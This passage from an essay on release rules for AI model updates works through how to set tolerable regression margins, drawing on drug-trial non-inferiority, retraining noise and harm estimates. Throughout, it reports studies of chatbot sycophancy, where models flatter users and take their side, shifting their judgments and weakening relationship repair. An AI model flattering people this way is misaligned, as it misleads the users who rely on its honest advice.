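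Comparing the incumbent with a withdrawn release, such as the GPT-4o update of April 2025, measures how far the incumbent is from a level the developer has already found unacceptable. The margin then has a clear meaning, but few behaviors have led to a withdrawal, and a release bad enough to withdraw will make the gain look large. Like any earlier release, it also differs from the incumbent in many ways besides the mitigation. For example, OpenAI reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, which was not the withdrawn version, and 0.052 for its successor, gpt-5-main. OpenAI trained GPT-5 against sycophancy, but the drop of 0.093 includes the effect of everything else that changed. Preserving half of that drop would let the next model score almost 0.099.

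### A full example from image generation

The most fully developed margin of this kind is for image generators, not language models. Some generators include a component that interprets images, which developers can use to grade the generator's output during training. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) reports that these grades can rise while independently measured quality falls, which it calls self-verifier capture. The paper's remedy is to have outside models grade a small share of the images.

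Chen and Pan wanted to know whether cheaper methods work about as well as having an outside model grade every image. Full outside grading is therefore like the standard drug in a drug trial, and training with no outside grading is like the placebo. The margin is either half the benefit of full grading or twice the standard error of the original model's score, whichever is larger. The second quantity is a floor that stops noise from making the margin impossibly tight. Chen and Pan fixed this rule before comparing any of the cheaper methods with full grading.

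They tested two generators, Scale-RAE and Show-o2, on two benchmarks that score how well images match their prompts. In points out of 100:

| Generator and benchmark | Benefit of full grading | Half the benefit | Two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-RAE, GenEval | 11.1 | 5.55 | 2.70 |
| Scale-RAE, DPG-Bench | 4.5 | 2.25 | 1.16 |
| Show-o2, GenEval | 7.4 | 3.70 | 2.30 |
| Show-o2, DPG-Bench | 3.8 | 1.90 | 0.96 |

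All four margins equal half the benefit, because that is the larger number in every row. Chen and Pan trained each method five times. Each method had to pass a non-inferiority test against full grading, with a 95% interval, on both benchmarks.

Seven of the eight methods passed on each generator. The best one chooses which images to send for outside grading. When it sent 1/16 of the images, it beat full grading on every benchmark. At 1/32 it passed, and its average scores were higher than with full grading. At 1/64 it lost 2.5 points on Scale-RAE's GenEval score, and the interval extended to a loss of 4.30, inside the margin of 5.55. A simpler method that sent 1/64 of the images on a fixed schedule failed, losing 5.9 points with an interval that extended to 8.07.

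Chen and Pan then varied the rule. Setting the floor at one or three standard errors instead of two changed no decision, because the floor would set a margin only once it reached 3.22 standard errors. When they left out the benefit and used two standard errors as the whole margin, the best method still passed at 1/32. The result at 1/64 is more fragile because it holds only if the margin allows a loss of at least 39.6% of the benefit. A rule that preserved two-thirds of the benefit would reverse it.

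The sensitivity analysis leaves out two choices that matter as much as those it covers. Chen and Pan halve the measured benefit rather than the lower end of its uncertainty range. If the errors in the two Scale-RAE scores are independent, that lower end is roughly 7.7 points on GenEval. Half of that gives a margin of about 3.9 points, which the best method would fail at 1/64.

The margin also depends on the choice of stand-in. Training without outside grading damaged Scale-RAE, lowering its GenEval score from 49.5 to 44.9, so part of the 11.1-point benefit comes from avoiding harm that the training itself caused. Full grading gains 6.5 points over the untouched model, and half of that is 3.25. With the untouched model as the stand-in on both benchmarks, only four of the eight methods would pass on Scale-RAE. The best method would still pass at 1/16 and 1/32 but not at 1/64. There is a good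 argument for Chen and Pan's choice, since it isolates what outside grading adds when the rest of the training stays the same. But nobody would want to release the damaged model, so keeping half of the improvement over it is a weak requirement.

The floor can also make the margin too large. On Show-o2, full grading beats the untouched model by only 0.9 points on DPG-Bench, while two standard errors are 0.96 points. The margin would then be larger than the entire benefit, which the M1 limit forbids in drug trials.

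### The nearest rules for language models

No language model developer seems to have published a release rule that fixes, in advance, what share of a measured improvement an update must keep. The closest example is the 3-point margin for compressed coding models in *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task*. This margin is smaller than 5.2 points, the smallest gain from replacing the 3-billion-parameter model with the 7-billion one at the same compression. A compressed model that passes has therefore lost less than a user would lose by switching to the smaller model. This is similar to requiring a preserved fraction of about 42%, but the margin was set after the results were known.

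Release rules elsewhere mostly use a flat number. The rule in *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) rejects a candidate if its accuracy on any earlier release's tests falls by more than 5 points, however much that release had gained. Claims about compressed models often cite a "recovery percentage", the share of the original model's score that survives. Unlike a preserved fraction, this is a share of the whole score, not of an improvement, and researchers calculate it after testing. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 16 sources of such claims and found none that declared a numerical margin in advance.

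### How much the developer can influence the result

A critic of the method can point out that the developer picks the stand-in, and that the pick can decide the verdict. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on an August update to ChatGPT, contains a series of scores that shows how. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policy was 81.6%, 83.9%, 85.2% and 96.7% for four earlier releases, and 90.1% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol. The loss from the last of the four is 6.6 points. Half of the earlier gain is 7.55 points if the oldest release is the stand-in, 6.4 points with the next one, and 5.75 with the one after that. On these point estimates the update passes with the oldest stand-in and fails with the other two. (OpenAI made the conversations deliberately hard and saw no increase in undesirable replies in online experiments.)

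A developer can answer this objection by naming the stand-in before the candidate exists. That prevents the developer from choosing one to make a particular candidate pass, but the developer still has a reason to prefer a bad one from the start. A stricter answer is to measure the gain from every plausible stand-in and use the smallest, which in this case gives 5.75 points, and the candidate fails.

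That incentive is the more serious difficulty, because a worse stand-in always produces a looser margin. In the running example, replacing the 12% model with one that scores 13% would raise the cautious gain to about 8 points. The margin at 90% would rise to 0.8, and the candidate would pass even though neither it nor the incumbent had changed. Chen and Pan's damaged model shows that a stand-in can be too weak without anyone trying to cheat. Requiring the stand-in to be a version that the developer released, or seriously considered releasing, would exclude the worst cases. A separate ceiling would limit how far the remaining weak stand-ins could loosen the margin, much as the CALIPSO investigators chose 2.5 points when the historical effect of antibiotics would have allowed far more.

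The fraction to preserve is still a judgment. The size of the gain, 7 points, doesn't determine whether half a point or three points of the problem may return. Defenders of the method can reply that this judgment is easy to state and dispute, because people who know nothing about confidence intervals can argue about how much of a solved problem may return. They can also drop the medical habit of preserving half the gain, which persists partly because stricter drug trials need too many patients. For a candidate with no true regression, an 80% chance of passing takes about 150 prompts at a margin of 3.5 points, which preserves half the gain, and about 3,800 at 0.7 points, which preserves 90%. The developer in the running example already has 10,000. The stricter margin requires more than that only if the candidate really is worse. For example, a candidate with a true regression of half a point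 would need about 46,400 prompts to pass reliably.

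## Margins from run-to-run noise

A developer who trains the same model twice, changing only the random numbers used in training, gets two models with different behavior rates. If one shows an unwanted behavior on 4.0% of prompts and the other on 4.4%, no deliberate change caused the difference. With a noise-based margin, the developer measures how large such differences get and blocks a candidate only if it is worse than the incumbent by more than this amount.

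One reason to base the margin on run-to-run noise is consistency. The incumbent's 4.0% came from one training run, and another run of the same recipe might have given 4.4%. The developer would presumably have released that model too, so blocking a candidate at 4.4% holds it to a standard that the incumbent met by luck. Sometimes the developer trains several copies and releases the best one. If rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of five copies will on average have a rate about 0.35 points lower than a typical copy's. The developer should then expect the next model from the same recipe to look like a regression of that size.

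Measuring noise also requires no moral judgment. Two engineers who disagree about how bad flattery is can rerun the same training and get the same estimate of the noise, and they need no stand-in for a placebo. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) states this view most strongly. After spending weeks comparing ways of training models to reason in Greek, Kirouane and Petrocheilos retrained one configuration with a new random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The score moved by 7.7 points, more than any effect they had been interpreting. They describe the spread across seeds as "the distribution of results produced by doing nothing at all" and argue that researchers have to compare every measured effect with it.

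### Where the noise comes from

The choice of prompts is one source of noise. The developer's prompts are a sample from all those that would have served equally well, and rerunning them doesn't show how much the rate would change with a different sample. The standard error estimates this from how much results differ between prompts, but drawing new prompts tests it more directly. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) does nearly this with 400 questions on which several other models endorse a wrong answer. When only the choice of wrong answer changed, the tested model gave in on 75.75%, 78.00% and 79.50% of the questions, a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

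Sampling of replies is another source. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates it from the choice of prompts with a standard identity:

total variance = variance of the average score between prompts + average variance between replies to one prompt.

To estimate the second part, the developer collects several replies to each prompt and computes the variance for each prompt separately. A common shortcut is to rerun the whole evaluation a few times and take the standard deviation of the totals. Wang shows that with 100 questions and five runs, the shortcut's estimate has about 500 times the variance of the prompt-by-prompt estimate. When Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, reply sampling usually added more noise than the choice of questions, but the choice of questions can add more when the developer makes the replies less random.

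Suppose the developer in the running example reruns the incumbent on the same 10,000 prompts, and 2% of the verdicts change. The variance of about 0.03 in the paired comparison then splits into roughly 0.02 from reply sampling and 0.01 from the choice of prompts. Averaging ten replies per prompt would cut the first part to 0.002, and the standard error would fall from 0.173 points to

√((0.01 + 0.002) / 10,000) = 0.0011, or 0.11 points.

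Graders also vary from run to run. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), even the most reliable grader model gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases on a set of open-ended conversations. Averaging over many replies removes most of this variation. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, had one grader score 200 replies per task ten times, and the 95% intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide. Those widths were still similar to the gaps between neighboring models in the ranking. Some of the noise is avoidable. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, attributes between 38% and 100% of each grader's variation across repeated runs to the randomness setting the researchers chose.

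Rerunning one grader does not measure disagreement between graders, which is the larger problem. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) broke down the uncertainty in a safety benchmark on which graders rated 94% of replies safe. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreement between graders about particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. Repeating the same call accounted for less than 0.5%. In this application and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. A measured regression should be less affected than a single rate, because the bias of a grader that is too strict with both versions largely cancels out. But if something in the candidate's style affects a grader's ratings, that bias remains in the comparison, and rerunning the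 grader will not reveal it.

### How much retraining changes a model

The remaining source is training itself. The only way to measure it is to train again, which is why developers seldom do. These are the three runs that Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared:

| Seed | Average score | Answers not in the requested format |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 3% |

The standard deviation of the scores is 4.4 points. The behavior rate in the last column varied far more than the scores. Another behavior barely varied, since all three models reasoned in Greek when asked in Greek. A developer therefore can't measure retraining noise on one behavior and apply it to the rest.

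Other studies have found that rates vary between training runs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained small models further on harmless data, using five seeds for each combination of model and data, and gave them 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Reply sampling accounts for some of that gap, but chance variation in 440 independent replies would produce a range of only about 4.6 points across five runs. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) found differences between two seeds of up to 2.3 points in the rate of harmful replies and up to 8 points in the rate of refusing harmless requests. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), five models trained on different samples of the same documents ended with rates between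 82% and 86%.

These experiments mostly involve small models or short additional training, so they may be weak evidence about the full training of a frontier model. They also report ranges more often than standard deviations. The running example assumes a standard deviation of 0.3 points, which is small compared with these figures, though a rate near 4% has less room to vary than one near 80%.

More evaluation doesn't remove retraining noise. *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026) estimates that most of the noise in a single training comparison comes from evaluation, but that a standard deviation of 0.0053 would remain even with unlimited samples per problem.

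Run-to-run noise can change which of two methods scores higher. *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, by Amogh Singh, compares GPTQ and AWQ, two methods for storing a model's weights in 4 bits each. Both use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights. Singh gave both methods the same 128 text samples, then repeated the comparison with four other draws from the same collection. The better method changed with the draw in 5 of the 8 pairings of four models with two benchmarks. In one pairing, the methods differed by 0.58 points on average, while GPTQ's score varied by 4.8 points between draws and AWQ's by 3.5. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the standard deviation between draws was 1.6 to 5.9 times the standard error from the choice of questions.

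A developer who ran this comparison only once could have picked the wrong method and still had a tight confidence interval. Averaging five draws helped. In 6 of the 8 cases, the ranking of the averages held up in at least 95% of simulated repetitions. This kind of noise is a good reason to distrust a ranking based on one run, but that doesn't establish that it is a good reason to release a worse model.

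### Reliable change in psychology

Clinical psychologists have a similar problem when a patient's depression score drops by four points after therapy, since the score might have dropped by four points anyway. In 1991 Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax proposed the Reliable Change Index, which divides the change by the amount that measurement error would typically produce:

SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

S_diff = √(SEM₁² + SEM₂²)

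RCI = (later score − earlier score) / S_diff

SD is the spread of scores between patients, and r is the test's reliability, which is 1 for a test that always gives the same patient the same score. SEM, the standard error of measurement, is the typical error in one score, and S_diff is the typical error in the difference between two scores. An index beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as a reliable change, because error alone would produce an index that large only about 5% of the time.

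Cacioli applied the index to the two model updates from the first section by treating each of the 2,000 questions as a patient and the share of correct answers in ten tries as its score. For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the measurement errors were 0.058 and 0.062, so

S_diff = √(0.058² + 0.062²) = 0.085,

and a reliable change had to exceed 1.96 × 0.085 = 0.167. Scores move in steps of a tenth, so a question counted as changed if the model gained or lost at least two correct answers out of ten. For Qwen the cutoff was 0.107, which also works out at two answers.

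From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, 306 questions reliably improved and 254 reliably worsened. The average score rose on the strength of the 52 left over. The changes were mostly large, with a median shift of nine answers in ten. They also followed a pattern: Qwen 3 got worse at law and better at the other three subjects, while Llama 3.1 got worse at physics. A developer who applies a noise threshold only to the overall rate would miss all of this. (The paper's Llama counts disagree with one another, with 426 changed questions in one place and percentages that imply 591 in another, so the Qwen figures are safer.)

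The index uses one cutoff for every question, which is a weakness when the scores are proportions, because a question the model gets right half the time is much noisier than one it always gets right. Even if the model's behavior hasn't changed, its score on the noisier question will move by two or more answers in about half of comparisons. Cacioli reports that separate noise estimates for easy and hard questions flagged even more changes. Chance can't explain most shifts of nine answers in ten, but smaller shifts are weaker evidence of a real change.

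### Limits that widen with a drug's own variability

Drug regulation has a closer precedent for the margin itself. To approve a generic drug, regulators usually require evidence that it delivers about as much of the active ingredient to the blood as the original. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two must lie between 80% and 125%. Some drugs vary so much from dose to dose in the same person that the original would often fail this test against itself in a trial of ordinary size. For these drugs, European rules let the limits for peak blood concentration widen with the original's variability:

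limits = exp(±0.76 × s),

where s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the peak when one person takes the original drug repeatedly. At s = 0.294, or about 30% variation, the formula gives the usual 80% and 125%. At 40% variation, s is 0.385 and the limits are about 75% and 134%. The FDA has a comparable rule.

This rule allows wider limits for more variable drugs, but with restrictions. The limits stop widening at 50% variation, where they reach about 70% and 143%. The estimated ratio must still fall between 80% and 125%, however variable the drug. The company must also show that the variability isn't due to a few outliers and argue on clinical grounds that a larger difference in peak concentration would not matter, so noise alone doesn't justify a wider limit.

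The scaling also depends on a property of the drug, so a company that enrolls fewer patients gets a less certain estimate of s but not, on average, a larger one. Retraining noise resembles s in this respect, whereas the standard error of an evaluation grows as the sample shrinks. Retraining noise differs from s in whether users have already experienced it. Patients on the original drug already experience its variation from one dose to the next, so a generic that differs by less exposes them to little that is new. Users of the incumbent model have only had one trained copy of it, so they have experienced its reply-to-reply variation but none of its retraining noise.

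### A tolerance from changed sampling settings

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a test whose tolerance comes from harmless variation in a model. The test gives the same prompts to the old and new models and scores each reply for toxicity from 0 to 1. A small neural network, φ, learns to tell the two sets of scores apart and bets on the difference. It starts with a wealth of 1, and each pair of replies multiplies that wealth by

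(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / exp(ε),

where ε is the tolerance. Dividing by exp(ε) ensures that a difference within the tolerance makes no money on average. The auditor declares a shift if the wealth ever reaches 20, which happens at most 5% of the time when the true difference is within the tolerance.

To choose ε, Richter and colleagues compared Llama 3 with itself under different sampling settings, including a higher temperature (which makes replies more random) and longer replies. The distance was 0.0038. An uncensored version of the model was 0.076 away, 20 times as far. With ε at 0.0038, the test flagged all five versions of Llama 3 that had received further training on unrelated tasks. For translation, they set ε at 0.0072, the distance they measured after adding worked examples to the prompt.

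Both tolerances come from deliberate changes in settings rather than pure run-to-run noise. A model's true distance from itself is zero, so repeating the same setup would give a tolerance of zero. The researchers therefore picked settings that were realistic but different enough to alter the model's behavior somewhat. This is reasonable, and users may already accept such changes, but it relies on a judgment about which changes are harmless. The test also raises an alarm only when the evidence of a shift is strong, so the absence of an alarm in a short test is weak evidence that behavior hasn't shifted, as with the no-detected-harm rule.

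### Two margins for the running example

The estimated regression in the running example is 0.5 points, with an upper bound of 0.785. The developer can build a noise margin from the evaluation or from retraining:

| Source of noise | Calculation | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation: standard error of 0.173 points | 2 × 0.173 | 0.35 points | Fail |
| Retraining: standard deviation of 0.3 points | 1.96 × √2 × 0.3 | 0.83 points | Pass |

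The retraining margin is the Reliable Change Index applied to the whole behavior rate. It includes a factor of √2 because the incumbent and the candidate each come from one training run, so both carry the noise. With a multiplier of 1 instead of 1.96, the margin would be 0.42 points and the candidate would fail. Choosing which noise to use and which multiplier to apply involves moral judgment, even though measuring the noise may not, and in this case changing either choice changes whether the candidate passes.

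The pass is also fragile. It requires a standard deviation above about 0.283 points. The measured 0.3 includes some reply sampling, which contributes about 0.1 points if the earlier split is right. Taking that out leaves

√(0.3² − 0.1²) = 0.283 points,

which gives a margin of 0.784 and a candidate that fails by a hair. A handful of retrainings can't settle a difference this small. If the 0.3 came from five runs with normally distributed rates, the 95% interval for the standard deviation would run from 0.18 to 0.86 points, and the margin from 0.5 to 2.4. A developer who followed the practice in drug trials and used the cautious end would set it at 0.5.

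A deeper objection is that retraining noise matters for a different decision. Kirouane and Petrocheilos wanted to know whether one recipe was better than another, so they had reason to discount the effect of a bad seed. A developer releasing a model wants to know whether these particular weights will behave worse for users, including when an unlucky seed is the cause. In the three Greek runs, a standard deviation of 4.4 points gives a margin of 12.2 points. Judging by the point estimates, the model from seed 43 could therefore replace the one from seed 42, even though it scored 7.5 points lower and ignored the requested format four times as often. The sensible response would be to train again or keep the old model.

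### Why a worse evaluation earns a looser limit

A margin of two standard errors has a more basic fault, because the developer controls the standard error. Here is the same estimated regression of 0.5 points, with the same discordance rate, on evaluations of different sizes:

| Prompts | Standard error | Margin (2 standard errors) | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.173 | 0.35 | 0.785 | Fail |
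| 1,000 | 0.547 | 1.09 | 1.40 | Fail |
| 100 | 1.73 | 3.46 | 3.35 | Pass |

(Half a point is half a prompt out of 100, so the last row is a calculated value that no single test could return.) The candidate is no better in the last row than in the first, but its margin is ten times as wide because the developer learned less about it.

This happens even though the table uses the strict non-inferiority test. A candidate passes if its estimated regression plus 1.645 standard errors is below two standard errors, so the estimate must be below 0.355 standard errors. A candidate with no true regression passes about 64% of the time, whatever the number of prompts. A candidate that is truly half a point worse passes about 53% of the time with 100 prompts and less than 1% of the time with 10,000. More testing therefore makes a harmful update more likely to fail without making a harmless one more likely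 to pass, which gives a developer who wants to ship a reason to test as little as possible.

Comparing only the estimate with the margin is worse, because the candidate passes whenever the developer uses fewer than about 4,800 prompts. This rule is nearly the same as the no-detected-harm rule with a margin of zero.

Careful researchers make a version of this mistake. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) needed pairs of models that were practically equal in toxicity, both on average and in the worst tenth of replies. Zhou set the tolerance for the worst tenth at twice the tolerance for the average, explaining that estimates for the worst tenth are noisier. But the difficulty of measuring extreme toxicity is unlikely to affect how much users mind it. However, Zhou fixed both tolerances before the main runs, also argued that each was negligible in practice, and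 reached the same conclusion after halving and doubling them.

Retraining noise is harder to inflate by accident, but developers have the same incentive to inflate it. The two good Greek runs differ by 0.2 points. Adding the failed run raised the standard deviation from about 0.14 to 4.4 points, so an occasional breakdown in training would give the developer a margin about 30 times as wide. European regulators close the equivalent loophole for drugs with the cap and the check for outliers.

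### What noise can settle

Even if run-to-run noise doesn't determine the margin, one use for it is to find the smallest margin a developer can test with a given number of prompts. With 10,000 prompts, a harmless candidate passes at least 80% of the time only if the margin is about 0.43 points or more. A developer who thinks users should bear a regression of at most 0.2 points would therefore need to collect more replies. Raising the margin to 0.43 points instead would repeat the fault in the two-standard-error rule.

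The other use is to limit how much leniency a developer can claim because of noise. If the retraining standard deviation is 0.3 points, a developer can plausibly attribute a regression of up to 0.83 points to noise, but not a larger one. Regressions below that limit aren't automatically acceptable. If half a point more of the behavior would seriously hurt people, the fact that retraining could also have caused the increase is a reason to retrain, or to find out why the recipe is so unstable.

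Under these conditions, the evaluation can test margins as small as 0.43 points, and run-to-run noise cannot justify a margin above 0.83 points. The candidate passes only if the margin is above 0.785 points, near the top of that range. Choosing a margin within the range requires some idea of how the extra bad replies affect the people who receive them.

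## Margins from harm to users

People worry about sycophancy and hallucination because they can lead a user to send an angry message, quit a job or stop taking a medicine. To set a margin, a developer can decide how much extra harm of this kind an update may cause, then calculate how large a regression would cause that much harm.

The main argument for basing margins on harm is that the other anchors don't reflect how serious the harm is. A behavior that annoys people and one that kills them could have the same past improvement of 8 points or the same retraining spread of 0.3 points. A margin based on harm would be loose for the first and strict for the second. Outsiders can also debate such a margin more easily, since people with no opinion on half a percentage point may well have one on five extra hospital admissions a week.

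### From tolerated harm to a margin

If an update raises the behavior rate, then

extra harms = exposures × regression × probability of harm per unwanted reply,

where exposures are the conversations in which the behavior could occur. Setting the extra harms to the largest number the developer will tolerate, and solving for the regression, gives

margin = tolerated extra harms / (exposures × probability of harm per unwanted reply).

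All the inputs for the running example are invented. Suppose users have 100 million relevant conversations a week, one sycophantic reply in 100,000 leads to a serious harm, and the developer will tolerate 5 extra serious harms a week. Counting one reply per conversation,

margin = 5 / (100,000,000 × 0.00001) = 0.005, or 0.5 points.

The candidate fails because its upper bound is 0.785 points. On these assumptions, the incumbent, at 4.0%, already causes 40 serious harms a week. The best estimate for the candidate is 45, which uses the whole allowance, and the upper bound corresponds to almost 48.

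The probability should cover only the harm that the reply adds. Someone who quarrels with a partner after a flattering reply might have quarreled after a frank one too, so the right figure is the chance of harm after the flattering reply minus the chance after the frank one. This is the hardest input to estimate, and the margin is very sensitive to it:

| Probability of harm per sycophantic reply | Margin | Verdict |
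|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 points | Pass |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 points | Fail |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 points | Fail |

The smallest of these margins is also impractical to test, because a candidate with no true regression would need about 742,000 prompts for an 80% chance of passing.

The formula gives smaller products wider margins, even though each user faces the same risk per sycophantic reply. With 1 million conversations a week instead of 100 million, the margin would be 50 points. A developer can avoid this by limiting harm per conversation instead of total harm. Five harms in 100 million conversations is one in 20 million, and dividing that by the harm probability gives 0.5 points for a product of any size. Total harm still matters in a gradual release, because a candidate that handles 1% of conversations can do only about 1% of the harm while the developer monitors it.

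### The smallest difference that patients notice

Many medical scores, such as those from questionnaires about tinnitus (ringing in the ears), have no obvious unit of harm. Researchers therefore look for the minimal clinically important difference, the smallest difference that patients notice or value. *Minimal Clinically Important Difference of Tinnitus Outcome Measurement Instruments* describes the usual method. Patients fill in the questionnaire before and after treatment and also rate how much better or worse they feel, a rating called the anchor. The researchers decide beforehand which rating counts as an important change, then measure how far the scores moved for patients who gave it. If patients who felt slightly worse had lost 7 points on average (an invented figure), a margin of 7 points or more would permit a loss that patients notice.

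The anchor-based method is widely used, and *The anchor design of anchor-based method* (Zhang, Xi and Huang, 2023) reviewed 340 articles on it. However, its results can be unreliable. *The minimal important difference of patient-reported outcome measures*, a review of questionnaires about urinary incontinence, rated all 78 estimates it found as low in credibility. In 42 of them, the answer researchers had chosen on the anchor did not represent a small but important difference.

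A developer could copy the method by having people use models with different behavior rates and asking them whether the replies had become worse. But the extra harm may be spread too thinly for anyone to notice. A user who has 200 relevant conversations a year would get nine sycophantic replies from the candidate model instead of eight. Across 100 million conversations a week, the same change would add half a million sycophantic replies.

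People also tend to like being flattered, and *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that they seldom notice it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), participants rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three unlabeled chatbots, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one over a neutral one and a challenging one. If user ratings are the anchor for the margin, an increase in sycophancy could count as an improvement.

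The method should work better for hallucination, because users do catch some false answers. But how much an error annoys users may have little to do with how dangerous it is. People interviewed for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) treated hallucinations as a routine nuisance and harmful advice as a separate kind of failure. A chatbot had told one of them to sterilize laboratory frogs with ethanol, which would have killed the frogs.

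### The FDA's limits on heart risk

The FDA has set a limit on harm itself. In 2008 it was concerned that new diabetes drugs might lower blood sugar while causing heart attacks. The main reason, according to Krentz and Hompesch, in *Cardiovascular Safety of New Drugs for Diabetes*, was rosiglitazone, a widely prescribed drug that one analysis had linked to heart attacks. FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) advised companies to count heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths among patients on the new drug and in a control group. What happened next depended on the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two risks:

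| Upper end of the interval | What the company had to do |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or more | Run a large safety trial before applying for approval |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | Usually run a trial after approval to show that the upper end is below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | Usually nothing further |

The guidance gives no derivation for either number, so it isn't a worked example of the harm formula, but the ratios can be converted into harms. If 20 in 1,000 patients in the control group had a heart attack or stroke each year (an invented rate), a ratio of 1.3 would mean 6 more per 1,000 each year, and a ratio of 1.8 would mean 16 more.

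The FDA did not consider such increases harmless. It warned that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end of its interval were below 1.8, because the increase would be statistically significant. The limits mostly set how much uncertainty to accept at each stage about a drug that seemed safe. In the running example, the ratio of the two behavior rates is 1.125, with a 95% interval from about 1.04 to 1.22. The candidate would meet the 1.3 limit, but its increase is also statistically significant, so the same warning would apply. A developer using a harm-based margin could therefore also reject any candidate with a clearly detected regression in a dangerous behavior.

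In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the limits and replaced them with a draft, FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). None of the heart trials companies had completed by then had found a higher risk of ischemic events (caused by blocked blood flow), and some had found a lower risk of heart problems. The draft sets no ratio but calls for at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the new drug, with 1,500 patients taking it for a year or more and 500 for two years or more. At least 1,200 patients should be over 65 or have heart disease or moderate to severe kidney disease. The agency's advisers wanted any trials after approval to depend on warning signs in each drug's data rather than on one rule for every drug.

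Without the trials, nobody could have known whether the limits were necessary. The trials also show that a developer who sets a strict margin because the probability of harm is unknown can relax it later, once there is evidence that the probability is low.

Regulators had an advantage over model developers because heart attacks are common enough to count in a trial. With the invented figures, the candidate would raise serious harms from 40 to 45 per 100 million conversations. To detect that increase reliably, a developer would need about 2.1 billion conversations with each version and a way to find out which users came to harm. With the harm formula, the developer measures the behavior rate instead, but then needs to estimate how often the behavior leads to harm.

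### How many users are at risk

Developers can count conversations, so exposure is the easiest input to obtain. Deciding which conversations are relevant is harder. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rough figures for three groups of users:

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
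| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The message figure for suicide also includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs. By a common estimate, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users around that time, so 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. These people show signs of distress or dependence, but the figures don't measure how many of them ChatGPT made worse.

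OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially, partly because the conversations are rare. If one message in 10,000 showed signs of psychosis, and a detector caught all of those but also wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the others, half of the flagged messages would be false alarms. Judging the replies is also difficult, and the clinicians who graded them for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

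### What sycophantic replies do to people

Experiments give the best evidence of cause and effect, but researchers can ethically test only mild harms. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute where members of an online forum had judged them wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or criticized them. In the third, 800 people talked to either a sycophantic or a critical chatbot about a real conflict from their own lives.

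After the live chats, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot felt 25% more strongly that they were in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 43% to 62% and 21% to 28% respectively. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants apologized or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50% after flattery. If a missing apology counts as a harm, the difference gives a harm probability of one in four. This probably overstates the effect of a regression, because the experiments had no neutral chatbot, and a model that doesn't flatter people doesn't necessarily criticize them.

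In a three-week study of 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot, told to affirm its users, with a neutral one, told to stay impartial. Users of the sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale) but spent no less time with other people. If this 0.19-point effect is proportional to the rate of sycophantic behavior, a regression of half a percentage point in that rate would lower average satisfaction by about 0.001 points.

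Sycophantic advice can also be better than no advice. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 participants a selection of 30 tasks, such as choosing investments or forecasting share prices. The chatbot mostly argued for what the participant was already inclined to do. Compared with not using a chatbot, talking to it still brought people with opposite inclinations 0.22 standard deviations closer together and improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer. Of the 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted it would drive people apart.

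But an update replaces one chatbot with another, so a comparison with no chatbot is the wrong one for setting a margin. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, it brought people together less. They suggest that users allow for the amount of flattery they are used to and are misled when it increases. If so, a regression could do more harm than the incumbent's existing rate would suggest, at least until users adjust. (Participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful, so the taste for flattery in the other experiments may have limits.)

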